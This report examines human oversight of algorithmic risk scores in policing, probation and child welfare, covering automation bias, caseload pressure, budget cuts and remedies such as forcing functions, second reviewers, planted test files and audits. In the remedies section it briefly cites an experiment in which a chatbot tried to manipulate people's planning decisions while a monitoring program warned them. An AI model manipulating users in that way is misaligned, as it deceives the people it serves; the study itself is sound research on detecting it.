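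In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) studied a task closer to a real job, searching X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. When they saw the automated advice before inspecting the image, the shorter limit made their decisions worse, as it did for people working without advice. When the advice came after they had inspected the image, the shorter limit worsened only the decisions of people working without advice. So an automated aid can protect against the effects of haste in some arrangements. But time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

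Only one of these deadline studies used people with professional training in the task. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse, as the experts gave more weight to the wrong advice. With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in the number of reversals.

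The effect of time pressure also seems to vary from person to person. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024), people solved logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. An average across participants can therefore hide a group that checks the AI much less under a deadline.

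The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that time pressure increases reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice. Rastogi and colleagues' results and the severity of the pathologists' errors support this, but the number of the pathologists' reversals does not. The luggage experiments better support the simpler claim that people make worse decisions when they have less time, and that having a tool does not reliably prevent this.

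None of these experiments involved a risk score or a real caseload. A deadline of a few seconds limits how much a person can look at, whereas a heavy caseload lasts for months and brings fatigue and interruptions. The patent examiners who granted weaker patents when they had fewer hours are a closer match to a real caseload, since they were professionals doing their usual work, but they had no advice from a machine.

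Unlike most laboratory participants, officers with too many cases can also choose which files to read. An officer with time for 14 of 60 files could keep much of the value of review by choosing those most likely to contain something the score has missed. But if he opens only the files whose scores surprise him, he will miss the wrong scores that match his expectations.

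## What happens to oversight when budgets and staff are cut?

In a public agency, the time an officer has for each case depends on how many officers the budget pays for and how many cases arrive. Budget cuts give agencies a reason to adopt risk scores, which can help them decide which work to leave undone. Cuts also shorten each review and remove services that a high score should lead to, such as drug treatment or housing, so even an officer who reads the file carefully may have little to offer.

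### A score adopted to ration work

In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) studied a mid-sized English police force that turned to risk scores after years of budget cuts. The force had set priorities by type of crime, with separate teams for the most pressing ones. It disbanded those teams and began to rank its work by how dangerous each person seemed. From 2016, software calculated a score for every suspect and convicted offender in the force's database.

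The score multiplies two numbers. The first is the person's estimated risk of reoffending, based on how many offences they committed in the past two years, how far apart and how recently. The second is a harm total. Each type of crime has a value, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and the software adds up these values over the person's whole criminal career. Suppose one man has a 10% risk of reoffending and a harm total of 800, while another has a 70% risk and a total of 100. The first man scores 80 and the second 70, although the second is seven times as likely to reoffend. Officers could see both numbers and how much of the harm was recent, so they could tell an old, serious record from a new run of offences.

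In 2018, Marciniak interviewed seven people in the force for about an hour each: a chief inspector, a detective chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant, two offender managers, a coordinator who helped assign work, and the manager responsible for getting staff to use the software. They came from a list of "power users", people who had given the developers feedback or used the software unusually often.

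The police welcomed the scores because they couldn't keep track of everyone. The chief inspector described a case in which officers answered a neighbour's call about a threat between two brothers and saw no great danger. A high score later prompted a colleague to look up the history of the young man who had made the threat. That history suggested he might well stab his brother, and the police put much stronger safeguards in place.

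The interviewees also said that when they didn't recognise a name near the top of the list, they checked the score against the case files, which were on the same system. One woman had reached the force's most-wanted list because she was among more than 20 people arrested in a murder inquiry. Prosecutors never charged her, and the score should have counted only convictions and cases still before the courts. Officers read her file and took her off the list. An offender manager pointed out that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness in the database. A wrong tick in a paper archive might never have mattered, but now it could change someone's score, so correcting records became an extra job for every officer.

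They knew the score also missed some dangers. The detective chief inspector recalled a woman who received threats by post and was later stabbed. The software gave little warning because the case moved quickly and it had no earlier offending to count.

The score also gave officers a new reason to fear blame. The chief inspector imagined someone pointing to the software after a serious incident and asking, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Unlike an officer who lowers a rating, this officer might not have made a choice, having never seen the score or having had nobody to send. The force was recording more possible dangers than it could deal with, and any of those records could count against someone after a tragedy. Officers therefore had to be ready to justify leaving a high scorer alone.

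Marciniak interviewed seven enthusiasts in one force and warns against generalising from them. He relied on their accounts of their own behaviour, and did not watch them make decisions, count how often they opened files or test the score's accuracy. The interviews are good evidence that busy officers can question a score, but weak evidence that most do. Even these enthusiasts knew only in general terms how the software worked, although it came with an explanation.

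### Capacity sets the cut-off

Working with one high-risk person could take the chief inspector's team three to six months, but new names reached the top of the list every week or two. There was no policy on whether to drop the people already on the list or add the new ones. The chief inspector relied on gut instinct and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

The cut-off that matters is the point on the list where the agency runs out of staff, whatever cut-off the tool's designers choose. The hypothetical agency described earlier assesses 10,000 people, 500 of whom will have the predicted outcome. In this example, it uses a tool with an AUC of 0.67, the average for police tools, and officers read files from the top of the ranking until they run out of time. The figures are based on scores that follow a bell curve of the same width among people with and without the outcome.

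| Files officers can read | People with the outcome in those files | Share of files | People with the outcome in unread files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 200 | 10% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 120 | 12% | about 380 |
| 500 | about 70 | 14% | about 430 |

If the agency's capacity falls from 2,000 files to 500, it misses about 130 more of these people, even though the tool is unchanged. But the share of reviewed files that turn out to matter rises, because officers now read only the files with the highest scores. A manager who judged the work by that share would wrongly conclude that the cut had improved it.

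The cut also keeps the officer from finding people the tool has missed, which is half of the job, because the officer now reads only the top of the list.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model what happens when an agency serves people in ranked categories until the money runs out. Everyone above the category where it runs out gets the service, everyone below gets nothing, and people within it have an equal chance. Suppose a programme has 100 places, with 40 people in the very high band and 160 in the high band. Everyone in the very high band gets a place, and the other 60 places give people in the high band a 37.5% chance. If a cut leaves 60 places, only 20 remain for the high band, and the chance falls to 12.5%. The 40% budget cut therefore reduces the high band's chance by two-thirds and doesn't affect the very high band.

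Such cuts can also widen the relative gap between social groups that are spread unevenly across the bands. In an example adapted from Moon and Guha, 41% of one group and 2% of another receive a service, and a small cut reduces these shares to 40% and 1%. The difference is 39 percentage points both before and after the cut, so an official who monitored only that figure would see no change. But people in the first group were about 20 times as likely as those in the second to get the service before the cut, and are 40 times as likely after it. This simplified model can't show how often real agencies produce such gaps, but it gives them a reason to check ratios as well as differences when they cut a service.

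### From twelve minutes to six

Suppose an agency receives 150 cases a day and has six reviewers, each with 300 minutes a day to review scores. Together they have 1,800 minutes, or 12 minutes per case. The agency then loses two reviewers, and the number of cases rises to 200 a day. The remaining four have 1,200 minutes, or six minutes per case. A one-third cut in staff and a one-third rise in cases together halve the time for each review.

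When the time per case is halved, reading time falls by more than half, because some tasks take as long as before. Suppose the total drops from twelve minutes to six, and opening the record and entering the decision still take four. The time left to read and think then drops from eight minutes to two. The child-protection teams in Douglas County spent about seven and a half minutes per referral on reading alone, which is more than the full six minutes.

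The reviewers could instead keep spending 12 minutes each on 100 of the 200 cases and approve the rest unread. The average would still be six minutes per case, so an agency that tracks only averages cannot tell whether its reviewers skim every file or ignore half of them.

A statistical tool still produces a score when the officer is in a hurry, but structured professional judgement relies on the officer to produce the rating, so a shortage of time affects the assessment itself. One example is the Active Risk Management System (ARMS), whose rating helps determine how often police visit a registered sex offender at home. Kent and colleagues describe a national evaluation, published in 2020, which found that forces had not gained all the intended benefits, mainly because of the staff time ARMS required, poor coordination between police and probation, and uneven training. In some forces, specialist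 officers' caseloads made it hard for them to complete assessments to the required standard.

The evaluation also found that officers struggled to rate some of the factors, and that ARMS did not suit some groups well, including people with learning disabilities or mental health conditions. Internal monitoring had not revealed the main failures. If a force completes all its ARMS assessments on time but some are poor, a manager who only counts completed forms will not notice.

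### Probation officers and their caseloads

Probation officers' answers in OASys feed into some of its predictions in England and Wales, so an officer who is short of time can weaken both the score and the review of it. The questionnaire has four to ten questions on each of ten factors that can change, so this part alone requires 40 to 100 answers. Kent and colleagues quote a 2006 study in which practitioners called OASys "the worst tax form you've ever seen" and lost interest in it because of its length. This is a particular problem in an overstretched service, because an officer who guesses the last 20 answers to save time will still get a score that looks precise.

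In October 2025, HM Inspectorate of Probation paused its regular inspections of adult probation to concentrate on public protection. Between then and June 2026, inspectors examined a total of 858 cases across all regions. According to the inspectorate's *Effective Practice Spotlight* (2026), fewer than half of the assessments met the required standard. Planning was sufficient in 57% of cases, and the work that followed was sufficient in 40%.

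HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Dynamic Inspection of Public Protection in London* reports that the region had 2,449 staff and 37,195 people on probation, about 15% of the national caseload. Staffing was improving, but a third of probation officer posts were vacant. In almost two-thirds of the 102 cases inspected, staff had failed to analyse the risk of harm to actual or potential victims. They often collected information without working out what it meant. In almost two-thirds of the cases where they should have recognised a change and adjusted their plans, they failed to do so.

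Oversight of a score depends on officers considering what the facts they record mean. An officer who only records a fact, such as the weapon in Mr X's cell, will probably leave the score as it is, despite having the information needed to override it.

London's offices also work under a national prioritisation framework, which sets out which work comes first when staff are short. All 18 of the region's local units were on its amber or red tiers, though fewer were on red than in 2022. Many staff had little experience of working any other way. Some seemed to believe the framework prevented them from doing things they should have done to protect the public, and they did not always raise their concerns with managers. Inspectors concluded that the framework had in some cases replaced professional judgement. This resembles automation bias, except that the officers were deferring to a rule about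 saving time rather than to an automated tool. When an emergency measure lasts for years, new staff can come to believe that the reduced job is the whole job.

HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026) attributes the over-reliance on procedure to staff shortages, turnover, sickness, inexperience and the pace of policy change. The inspections can't separate these causes because there was no fully staffed region for comparison. Inspectors also judged the quality of officers' work, not the accuracy of OASys scores or the effect of overrides.

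Not every vacancy results from a cut. London was trying to recruit, but vetting took so long that some candidates withdrew. An unfilled post reduces the time available for each case as much as an abolished one does, but more money alone may not fill it. New officers also need time to learn, and they need support from experienced colleagues who are already overloaded. Inspectors were particularly concerned about poor risk management by trainees, who were not consistently getting enough supervision.

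The pressure has continued since the inspections. The Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026) reported in December that members of Napo, the probation officers' union, had voted to strike over pay and workloads. They had not set strike dates but had begun other industrial action.

### The work of repairing a tool

Staff also spend time working around tools that don't fit their cases. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a private agency contracted by Wisconsin to provide child-welfare services. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced. The case managers had about 20 cases each, and most people in that job left within two years.

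State rules required the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which has 104 items. CANS rates a child's needs and does not predict harm, so it is not strictly an advisory risk tool, but its users faced a similar problem. Its designers meant it to help professionals share information about a child, but the state also used the answers to recommend mental-health services, choose a level of foster care and set the foster parents' pay.

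Caseworkers sometimes could not follow the CANS recommendation, for example when no residential centre had a place. They would then change the child's scores until the output matched an available home. They also raised scores in advance for one child who became severely unwell every holiday season, because CANS covered only the previous 30 days. Payments fell as a child's behaviour improved, which penalised good foster parents, so caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to stop placements from breaking down.

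Saxena and Guha call this "repair work". It takes time from people who have little to spare, and it damages the records, because the Wisconsin caseworkers made the data less accurate, often to get a better result for the child. Exaggerated scores sent some children to therapy they did not need, which an underfunded system had to pay for. The English officers who corrected a wrong tick box were also doing a kind of repair, but theirs made the data more accurate. An auditor who counted overrides would miss most of the Wisconsin repairs, because the caseworkers changed the answers before accepting the output.

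A tool can also create work for another team. In the same child-welfare system, an algorithm referred foster children at risk of sex trafficking to a specialist unit. Whoever set the referral criteria in effect set the unit's workload, but the unit got no extra resources to handle the flood of referrals, and the children who most needed its expertise got too little attention.

The agency had better results with a simpler tool of its own. Staff used it to discuss and score seven aspects of a child's situation and to follow them over time. They liked it, and supervisors said it helped them train new colleagues. But the agency had paid for extensive training and specialist supervision, and had set aside meetings for using the tool. The tool's success depended on giving staff more time for each case, which is hard for an agency that adopts a tool to save money.

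### Would AI note-taking free time for review?

Newer AI tools can transcribe an interview, draft case notes and summarise a long file. Reviewers in the hypothetical agency had six minutes per case and spent four of them on administration. If an AI tool cut that to two, they could spend four minutes reading each file instead of two.

But the agency could use the saved time to handle more cases. The four reviewers have 1,200 minutes a day, enough for 300 cases at four minutes each. Two of those four minutes would go to administration, still leaving only two for reading. The agency would handle 50% more cases, but its oversight would be no better. Whether the saved time goes to review depends on how many cases managers assign, and a manager with a backlog has a reason to assign more.

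London's probation service tried to relieve its officers without using AI, by giving central teams some of their assessments and some of the checks with police and children's services. HM Inspectorate of Probation found that the central teams made key processes faster and more consistent. It also found that supervising officers sometimes understood their own cases less well and could not always easily find important information about children and victims.

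An AI summary could have the same effect, since the officer would get the conclusions without reading the material behind them. If the summary of Mr X's file left out the weapon, an officer who compared the score with the summary would find nothing wrong. Checking the summary against the file would use up some of the time it saved. But an officer with six minutes would not read a long file in full anyway, and a good summary might include a warning from page 80 that the officer would otherwise have missed.

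The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026), a note of an expert meeting held in October 2024, reports good evidence that apps and chatbots help when they support the relationship between probation staff and the people they supervise rather than replace it. The experts also thought that a technology's effects depend more on the setting than on what the technology can do. This point also applies to note-taking software, which they did not discuss. Agencies could test it by recording how long officers spend in each file, and how many cases they receive, before and after the software is introduced.

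### When the services are missing

An officer who has read the file and judged the risk correctly still needs the means to act on it. In the force Marciniak studied, police could respond to a high score with support or control. Support meant finding the person drug treatment, housing, mental-health care or work, mostly through other organisations whose budgets had also shrunk, while control, such as arrest, relied mainly on the force's own staff.

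The score changed whom officers arrested first. They might give priority to a man wanted only for shoplifting because his score marked him as dangerous. The neighbourhood sergeant described another man who had caused repeated trouble in the city centre. Police obtained a court order banning him from the areas where he had been offending. Breaking such an order is punishable by up to five years in prison, and the sergeant thought the officer responsible wanted "to see him locked up".

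Marciniak worries that a force in this position may become very efficient at arresting its highest scorers while doing little about the addiction or homelessness behind their offending. Those people leave prison with the same problems and a longer record, which keeps their scores high. He inferred this from the interviews and did not compare arrests and referrals before and after the cuts. Police had not given up on support. The sergeant had noticed a man filling in housing forms in the doorway where he slept, and took it as a sign that the man might be ready for help.

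Losing services can also make false positives much more harmful, because a flag that once brought an offer of help may now mainly attract police attention. The agency would then have reason to raise its cut-off or stop using the score for that purpose, but it may not reconsider a decision made years earlier just because its budget was cut.

Probation has a similar shortage. In April 2025 inspectors rated the national arrangements for providing services "Inadequate", their lowest rating, according to Russell Webster (2025), who writes about drugs and crime. Webster also reports that in Kent, Surrey and Sussex that November, work to keep people safe had improved since the previous inspection, but both assessment and delivery still met the standard in less than half of cases. HM Inspectorate of Probation found that delivery was the weakest part of the work across all regions, partly because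 people waited too long for places on programmes. A more accurate risk score may make no difference to someone who is still waiting for a place.

### Is ranking by score better than the alternatives?

An agency that can read only 1,000 of its 10,000 files has to choose which ones. With the average police tool in the earlier example, the 1,000 highest scorers would include about 120 of the 500 people who will have the outcome, compared with about 50 in a random 1,000. So even a fairly weak tool would let the same staff reach more than twice as many of them. Kent and colleagues argue more broadly that police cannot avoid assessing risk, and that an imperfect tool is often better than none because unaided judgement has its own errors and biases, which are harder to inspect.

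Few agencies would choose at random. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a tool with whatever the agency would do without it, which is often to sort people by category. In American housing programmes, for example, the categories reflected health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help. The English police force had previously ranked its work by type of crime, so a dangerous man wanted for shoplifting would have been low on the list. The score was therefore plausibly an improvement, but Marciniak did not test this.

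Moon and Guha discuss two other options, lotteries and serving people in the order they arrive. Both are arguably fairer as procedures, since nobody gains or loses by resembling other people in a database. But both are hard to defend when some people are in much greater danger than others, and arrival order also favours those who know how to ask for help. Under arrival order, a child protection agency would visit a family because someone had reported it early in the day.

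The comparison with chance also leaves out what the tool costs. Durham gave up HART because of the resources needed to maintain it. If running a tool costs as much as one reviewer, the hypothetical agency with four reviewers gives up 300 minutes of review time a day, or 25 reviews of 12 minutes each. Liu and colleagues cite an argument that such tools can more than pay for themselves, partly because one agency can reuse another's tool. They also note that a tool often performs differently in a new place, and that an agency may achieve more by adding resources than by changing who receives the existing ones.

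They also worry that predictive tools can make austerity look legitimate and so help to keep resources scarce. A ranked list lets an agency claim that it is handling the greatest risks first. The claim may be true, but in the example about 380 of the 500 people who will have the outcome are among the 9,000 whose files nobody reads. The risk in that group is about 4.2%, only slightly below the 5% average for everyone assessed. Ranking by score is a sensible way to decide which files to open first, but it gives an agency very little reason to believe that the people in the unopened files are safe.

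## Which remedies improve oversight, and what do they cost?

Most proposals for better oversight would require officers to spend more time on each case, when time is already short. We can estimate how much time they would take using the hypothetical agency with four reviewers and 200 cases a day. It has 1,200 minutes a day for reviews, or six per case, and only two of those six are left for reading.

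### Training on the tool's mistakes

The Council on Criminal Justice wants everyone who operates a tool to learn its limitations, its known failures and the danger of automation bias, with refresher sessions that use monitoring results. A useful session would include both old files in which the score was sound and old files in which it was wrong for a reason the officer could have discovered, such as an investigation missing from a family's history. Officers who practised only on the tool's failures might learn to distrust all its scores, and would then override correct scores as well as wrong ones.

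Green cites research showing that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. He thinks the task itself is the difficulty, because an agency adopts a tool that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check the predictions. This objection is weaker when officers have facts in the file that are missing from the tool's inputs, and training can at least teach them which facts those are.

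A short warning can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments, with 616 people in all, that tested a message stressing that an AI system's recommendations might be wrong. Most participants classified 60 pictures of tissue samples with the system's help and then 25 without it. The warning reduced how much of the system's bias participants picked up.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that tried to manipulate people while they planned a trip and a work presentation. People followed 71.7% of its loaded recommendations without a warning, and 53.7% when a second program detected the manipulation and warned them. An agency can rarely copy this, because if it knew which scores were wrong, it would correct them. A general warning beside all 200 scores a day would not tell an officer which to doubt, and officers would probably soon stop noticing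 it. But software could flag a record that has a gap, or a file that someone has added to since the tool calculated the score.

A three-hour training course like Douglas County's would take 12 hours of the four reviewers' time, less than one day's reviewing, though the agency would have to repeat it as staff left. Training doesn't lengthen reviews, so an officer who has learned to look for a missing investigation still has two minutes to find it.

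### Judging before seeing the score

An officer who sees the score first may read the file looking for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to make the officer record a judgement before the score appears. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a requirement to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

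The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

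| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not improve their overall accuracy. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and a rough calculation from adjusted averages suggests that people's accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. The researchers did not test that difference, but it fits the rule that review helps only if people correct more errors than they introduce. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its advice.

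Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for immediate advice. They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but that difference was not statistically significant. Across all the designs, participants handled wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), Buçinca says participants disliked the interventions, while another researcher, Riva, suggests professionals making high-stakes decisions may tolerate more friction.

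People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", gained the most. They were also the ones who liked forcing significantly less than immediate advice. In an agency, forcing might therefore be most helpful to officers who already tend to think hard, but also annoy them more than their colleagues.

Later results are mixed. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who had to respond in writing to each warning did no better than people who got no warning, although with 30 people per group the study could have missed a modest benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. Those decisions are much closer to an officer's work than choosing ingredients is.

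Officers' judgements may also be influenced by the tool even when they record them before seeing the score. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with biased advice later made the same kind of errors without it. An officer who has seen thousands of scores may have learned to judge cases as the tool does, including its errors. Douglas County's teams also showed that people who see the score last may question it only when it contradicts their own judgement.

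Typing a first judgement would take perhaps 30 seconds, the same as the waiting period in the experiment. Over 200 cases this comes to 100 minutes a day, or 8% of the reviewers' time. It would also leave them only 90 seconds of their two minutes for reading, so the first judgement may be little more than a guess. But an agency that records the first judgement, the score and the final decision can see how often the score changes reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

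### Explanations, probabilities and flags

In *To Trust or to Think*, every participant who received the AI's advice also got an explanation. Those who saw it immediately still found the right ingredient in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Telling some of them how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which giving people part of an explanation made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which full explanations helped more than partial ones, so leaving something out may not be what helps.

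These tasks have answers that people can check. Someone who sees why a program chose a route can add up the distances. But an explanation of a risk score lists what the model counted, and nobody can verify from that list whether a man will reoffend. An officer can still use the list to notice that the tool counted three earlier arrests when the file shows two. The officer can also see that the tool has already counted the man's age, and avoid counting it again. Kent and colleagues want officers to know every variable in a tool so that they avoid this double counting.

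The form of the advice may matter more than the explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations swayed both groups, but their decisions did not become biased when a similarly biased system only attached a descriptive flag.

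This result is in tension with the Council on Criminal Justice's advice to present a tool's outputs as recommendations. The label "history of missed hearings" leaves more of the decision to the judge than "cash bail" does. But the experiment used biased advice, which people were right to resist, and they might resist a good flag just as easily.

Displays of uncertainty need similar care, because there are two kinds of uncertainty. A score of 3% already measures how uncertain the outcome is, but not how reliable the score itself is. That reliability depends on things like how many questions the officer left unanswered and how many similar people were in the original data. If the display reads "3%, with 12 answers missing", the officer can try to fill in the missing answers. Reading such a line takes perhaps ten seconds each time, or 33 minutes a day across the agency.

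### Reasons and second opinions

Kent and colleagues want officers to write down why they override a tool, as does the Council. A written reason lets a supervisor spot an override based on something the score already includes. But if officers don't have to explain why they agree with the tool, the rule also encourages them to agree.

Suppose a proper reason takes three minutes to write and the agency's reviewers override 20 of the day's 200 scores. Giving reasons for the overrides takes 60 minutes a day. Giving them for all 200 decisions would take 600 minutes, half of the reviewers' time. To save time, the computer could ask for reasons for only one in ten agreements, picked at random after the reviewer has entered the decision. That would add 54 minutes to the 60 spent on overrides. Agreeing would still be quicker on average, but reviewers could no longer count on agreeing without being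 asked for a reason.

People can also invent a reason after they have decided. *AI Watchdog* suggests that people made to reflect on a chatbot's recommendation of a particular brand talked themselves into accepting it, though this explanation for its results is untested.

Allegheny County required both a written reason and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and Green listed these in 2022 among practices that researchers still needed to evaluate. The effect of a second reviewer depends heavily on who can overrule whom. Take the officer who corrects 60% of a tool's 100 errors and spoils 5% of its 900 right answers, and add an equally good colleague whose mistakes are unrelated to hers:

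| Who can override the tool | Tool's errors left | Right answers spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One officer | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Either of two officers | 16 | 88 | 104 |
| Two officers, only if both agree | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Two who must agree, but the first proposes half as many overrides | 82 | 1 | 83 |

If either can override, they catch more of the tool's mistakes but spoil so many right answers that the agency would do better without them. Requiring both to agree gives the lowest total. It also adds fairly little work, because the colleague reads only the 105 cases in which the first officer wants to override, instead of all 1,000. But that gain nearly disappears if having to persuade a supervisor stops the first officer from proposing half of her overrides, good and bad alike. The total is then almost the same as when she works alone, as the last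 row shows.

Real colleagues would gain less than this, since two people reading the same file tend to miss the same things. The rule also leaves 64 of the tool's errors in place instead of 40, which matters if those errors put people in custody. An agency could require a second opinion only for overrides that increase control over someone and let one officer approve those that reduce it, but this would suit bail better than victim protection. Second reviews of 20 overrides a day, at 12 minutes each, would take 240 minutes, a fifth of the agency's reviewing time.

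### Choosing which cases to read properly

The four reviewers spend 800 minutes a day on administration and have 400 left for reading. They can read all 200 files for two minutes each, or read 50 for eight minutes each and leave the other 150 unread. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of work, in which an operator monitors individual outputs and a specialist reviews the borderline cases.

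"Doubtful" can mean several things, and each meaning selects different people. Someone scoring 31% when the medium band begins at 30% is borderline, because a minor correction would change the label. Someone who left half the questionnaire unanswered may have a score far from any band's boundary, but that score rests on incomplete information. Stakes also matter, because a possible mistake about custody deserves more reading time than one about sending a leaflet, even if the score is the same. An agency should also keep a few of the 50 places for files chosen at random, so that it can find out what it is missing among the cases it considers safe.

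The strongest evidence for varying the treatment of cases comes from a successor to the meal experiment. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose what help to give with each decision about prescribing exercise. The options were a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request or nothing. The choice depended on the AI's confidence, what the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who received help chosen to improve accuracy did significantly better than those who received any fixed kind. People and AI together also did better than either alone, which is rare in such studies.

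This method uses a program trained on decisions with known right answers, which risk scores lack. A probation service waits two years for an outcome and never learns what a detained person would have done if released. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for advice when it was optional, which counts against simply showing the score on request.

Selective review takes no extra staff time, but under the British regulator's draft guidance the 150 unread cases could count as automated decisions. Selective review is safer where an unread case leads only to a routine letter.

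### Planted cases and audits

Planted cases can show whether officers' overrides help, which an override rate cannot. The agency adds prepared files to the normal queue, some with a sound score and some with an error that careful reading would reveal. It then counts how many errors the officers correct and how many sound scores they make worse. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

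The error planted in a test file has to make the score wrong, for example by leaving out an investigation or including somebody else's conviction. The case of a real man who scored 2% and then offended would make a bad test, because the score may have been right. The system must also intercept the test file once the officer has decided, so that nobody sends police to an invented address.

Suppose the agency writes 50 such cases, half with errors, and shows each to all four reviewers over 100 working days. Each reviewer sees 25 errors, so the team has 100 chances to catch one. If they catch 60, the team's true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. For a single reviewer who catches 15 of 25, the true rate might be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The agency can therefore learn whether its oversight works long before it can fairly rank its staff. Using the results to punish people would also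 teach them to look for planted files instead of wrong scores. Reviewing the cases takes 12 minutes a day across the team, and writing them, at an hour each, takes another 30 minutes a day.

Audits of real decisions look for patterns in how officers use the tool. Kent and colleagues recommend tracking how often officers override it and in which direction, with particular attention to downward overrides. Green adds that agencies should check overrides for racial disparities, which is the most direct way to detect selective adherence. If an officer lowers ratings for 12% of one group and 6% of another at the same scores, the difference needs an explanation. Distinguishing that difference from chance takes about 350 people in each group, so a small agency may need years of records or shared data from a neighbouring agency.

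Such counts take little work to collect from computer logs. They don't show whether the tool or the staff member was right, so someone also has to reread a sample of files without seeing the score or the decision. Rereading twenty files a month at 30 minutes each takes ten hours, or about 30 minutes per working day.

Outcomes are harder to audit, because when supervision prevents an offence, a correct high rating looks like a false positive. Kent and colleagues warn that retraining a tool on records of these outcomes can make it less accurate. Some randomised trials can distinguish a prevented offence from an overestimated risk, but they need substantial resources and national approvals.

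### Limits on caseloads

A caseload limit deals with the shortage of time directly. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the agency's four reviewers can handle 100 of the 200 cases that arrive each day. A limit without more staff would therefore produce a backlog of 500 cases a week. To review every case properly, the agency would need eight reviewers. This is by far the most expensive remedy, but training, explanations and second opinions all depend on it, because they only work if someone has time to read the file.

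None of the forcing or warning experiments tested a caseload limit. The closest evidence remains the research on patent examiners, which makes it likely that more time would improve reviews of risk scores but doesn't show by how much, or whether 12 minutes is the right amount. An agency could find out by giving reviewers different amounts of time for the planted cases.

Agencies can save some staff time by using tools with fewer questions. Kent and colleagues note that some tools require more than 100 pieces of information, although fewer would predict equally well. COMPAS gathers data on 22 scales, while research consistently finds that a few facts, mainly age and sex, are the strongest predictors. If officers spend ten seconds on each of 60 questions, dropping 30 that add nothing to the prediction saves five minutes per person assessed. Some of those answers may help staff plan support,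 so an agency should check before removing a question.

### Proving that oversight works before adopting a tool

Green doubts that any of these measures can fix a policy that assumes oversight will work. He would require an agency to justify the tool in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The agency would first decide whether to use the tool at all. Some uses should be banned however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. People should decide alone if the decision requires a lot of discretion and the tool is poor, while the decision can rest mostly on the tool if it requires little discretion and the tool is good. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency would add the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

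Then the agency would have to show that its staff can do the oversight it plans. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public to find obvious failures, laboratory tests with practitioners, and monitoring after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. His model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a public report, an open meeting, and then the city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

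Kent and colleagues see a strong argument for using a tool if it is even slightly more accurate, fair or consistent than unaided judgement. Their conditions are independent validation on the people the agency will assess, regular checks of accuracy across groups, and an oversight body with the power to require retraining. They also see a growing case for a national body to evaluate tools, so that each force doesn't have to do it alone.

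These conditions are stricter than the phrase "better than nothing" suggests. Kent and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had independently evaluated OASys, which the probation service of England and Wales has used for two decades. Tool developers helped write much of the published research on it.

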